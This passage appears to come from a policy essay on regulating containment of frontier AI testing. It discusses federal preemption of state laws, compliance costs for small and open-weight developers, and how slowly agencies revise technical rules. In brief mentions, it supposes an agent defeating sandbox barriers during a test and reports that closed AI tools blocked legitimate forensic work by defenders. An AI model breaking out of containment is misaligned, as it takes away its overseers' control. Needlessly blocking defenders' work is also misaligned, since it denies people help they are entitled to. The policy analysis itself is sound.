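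That estimate has little bearing on containment, because it does not measure what any company spends on complying with a safety law. About $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the result depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The count of bills covers state AI legislation in general, but only three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The transparency rules in those laws are substantially the same, as Bullock notes, although Illinois also requires independent audits. None of the three laws sets a standard for test environments, so developers do not yet face conflicting state rules on them.

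States could adopt different rules in future, and there would then be a good case for a single standard. A developer in California may send its model to an evaluator in another state that rents computers in a third. If the three states had different rules for monitoring or permitted connections, engineers would have to work out which applied to each run, with little benefit to anyone else.

OpenAI has proposed reaching a single standard through what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws and Congress then turns them into national law. In its policy agenda, OpenAI supports state efforts to align around the three existing acts, and Lehane says states should keep legislating until Congress acts. Under the company's June blueprint, Congress would then override the state laws.

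Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, her analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that Congress can override state law with a single sentence, but the federal tests and assessors meant to replace it may take years to build. In the meantime, companies would be subject to neither. The risk is greater for containment than for most subjects because no agency has yet drafted a standard.

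The proposals also differ in which state rules they would override. The Great American AI Act would probably override a state rule on test environments, because its definition of development, which Bullock quotes, includes evaluating a model before deployment. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, is narrower and, according to Broadband Breakfast, would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A state containment rule might survive because it falls outside these categories, though a developer would probably argue that checking compliance amounts to an audit. Baker Botts describes the preemption in Anthropic's draft bill similarly, so the same argument could arise there.

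Bullock considers it a reasonable compromise for Congress to replace state laws on a subject with a strong federal regime on the same subject. He objects to removing more than Congress replaces. For containment, a drafter could put this into one sentence:

> A state containment requirement stops applying to a run on the day a binding federal containment standard first applies to that run.

This would give developers a single rule without leaving a gap. The 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate go further and want a federal minimum that states may exceed, because a weak federal standard could otherwise cancel a strong state one. Trahan's latest version of the FRONTIER Act takes that approach. For technical matters such as network settings, a single federal standard is probably worth more than the freedom to exceed it, but only if the standard is good. Congress could let states exceed it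 until an independent review has found that it works.

### Small firms and open-weight developers

According to NDTV, critics close to the White House say that the big laboratories are lobbying for rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a law cost every company $5 million a year, that would be less than 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $70 billion, but 10% for one with revenue of $50 million.

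Most of the proposals exempt small companies for this reason. Lehane wants the rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill covers only companies that develop very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The 10% figure also overstates the burden on the smallest companies that the FRONTIER Act would treat as large. These companies must have spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over 36 months, which averages about $333 million a year, so $5 million would add about 1.5% to their yearly spending.

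An exemption doesn't fully answer the objection. Khan calls pre-release audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to become a frontier developer. She adds that nobody can say whether OpenAI's blueprint protects new companies or established ones until Congress sets the threshold and decides who pays for compliance.

Containment costs fall less unevenly on small and large companies than audit costs do, because they are only partly fixed. A company that runs more tests pays more for checks, logs and monitoring. The draft standard requires the expensive items, independent attackers and an approved safety case, only for the most dangerous runs. Small evaluators are most at risk from these costs, because they may have to carry out such a run on a short contract. The developer that supplies the model could pay for those items, or a public body could provide an approved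 environment.

Open-weight developers raise a separate concern. NVIDIA and its partners argue that "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems would weaken defensive capacity" and make everyone dependent on a few closed providers. Hugging Face's investigation of the intrusion is a good example. Closed AI tools could not distinguish the company's defenders from attackers and blocked part of the forensic work, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

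The example supports keeping such models available, which is a matter of dispute. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) reports that the alliance appeared while the White House was considering limits on access to Chinese open models. An industry letter supporting open weights had come out a few days earlier. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined the signatories, although both mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not. A containment rule would not affect this dispute, because it would require a developer to isolate its dangerous tests before publishing a model's weights but would not stop publication. It would not affect Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 either, since analysing logs is not a hacking test.

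AI Central says that open-weight developers cannot accept embedded evaluators because they have no central organisation to embed them in. This may be true of volunteer projects, but many of the best-known open models come from companies with offices and staff. A university or small firm that downloads the weights and runs its own hacking test is a harder case. Its burden under a containment rule would mostly be keeping the test offline. That should be easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because the tester can run the model on its own computers without connecting to the developer.

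### Rules that go out of date

Even supporters of regulation accept that law is slow. Wiener, Bores and Didech wrote in September that AI is likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". Anthropic announced new rules for outside testers about a month after disclosing its first incidents, but Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by the end of November.

Khan gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Legislators tend to leave such definitions to experts, so anyone drafting a containment rule should worry about a similar delay.

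The usual answer is to let an agency update the details. Bullock considers this a major advantage of federal law over state law, because the Commerce Department has experience writing complex technical rules. The Illinois act, by contrast, gives no agency explicit power to write rules about its audits. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and only a new law or a court case can make that phrase more precise.

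Khan points out that an agency that keeps revising its standards is constantly open to influence from whoever understands the technology best, which in this field means the companies it regulates. Federal law guards against this by requiring the agency to publish proposed rules, invite comments and give reasons for each change. NIST would have to follow these steps if it revised a binding containment standard every year, so a revision could take many months and might arrive after the models it was meant for.

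This matters most for the number of attacks a sandbox must withstand and the list of models a containment rule covers, both of which will need frequent revision. The duties to check for an open connection and to stop after an agent has defeated a barrier will not, because neither depends on how capable the model is. Congress could therefore write those two duties into the statute and leave the rest to an agency.

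Congress should say explicitly that the agency may regulate test environments, whatever else it leaves to the agency. Bullock notes that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that interpret broad grants of power generously, and he recommends that Congress give agencies clear statutory authority to enforce any duty it wants obeyed. Otherwise, a developer that disliked a containment standard would have a good chance of defeating it in court by arguing that Congress had mentioned only audits and transparency.
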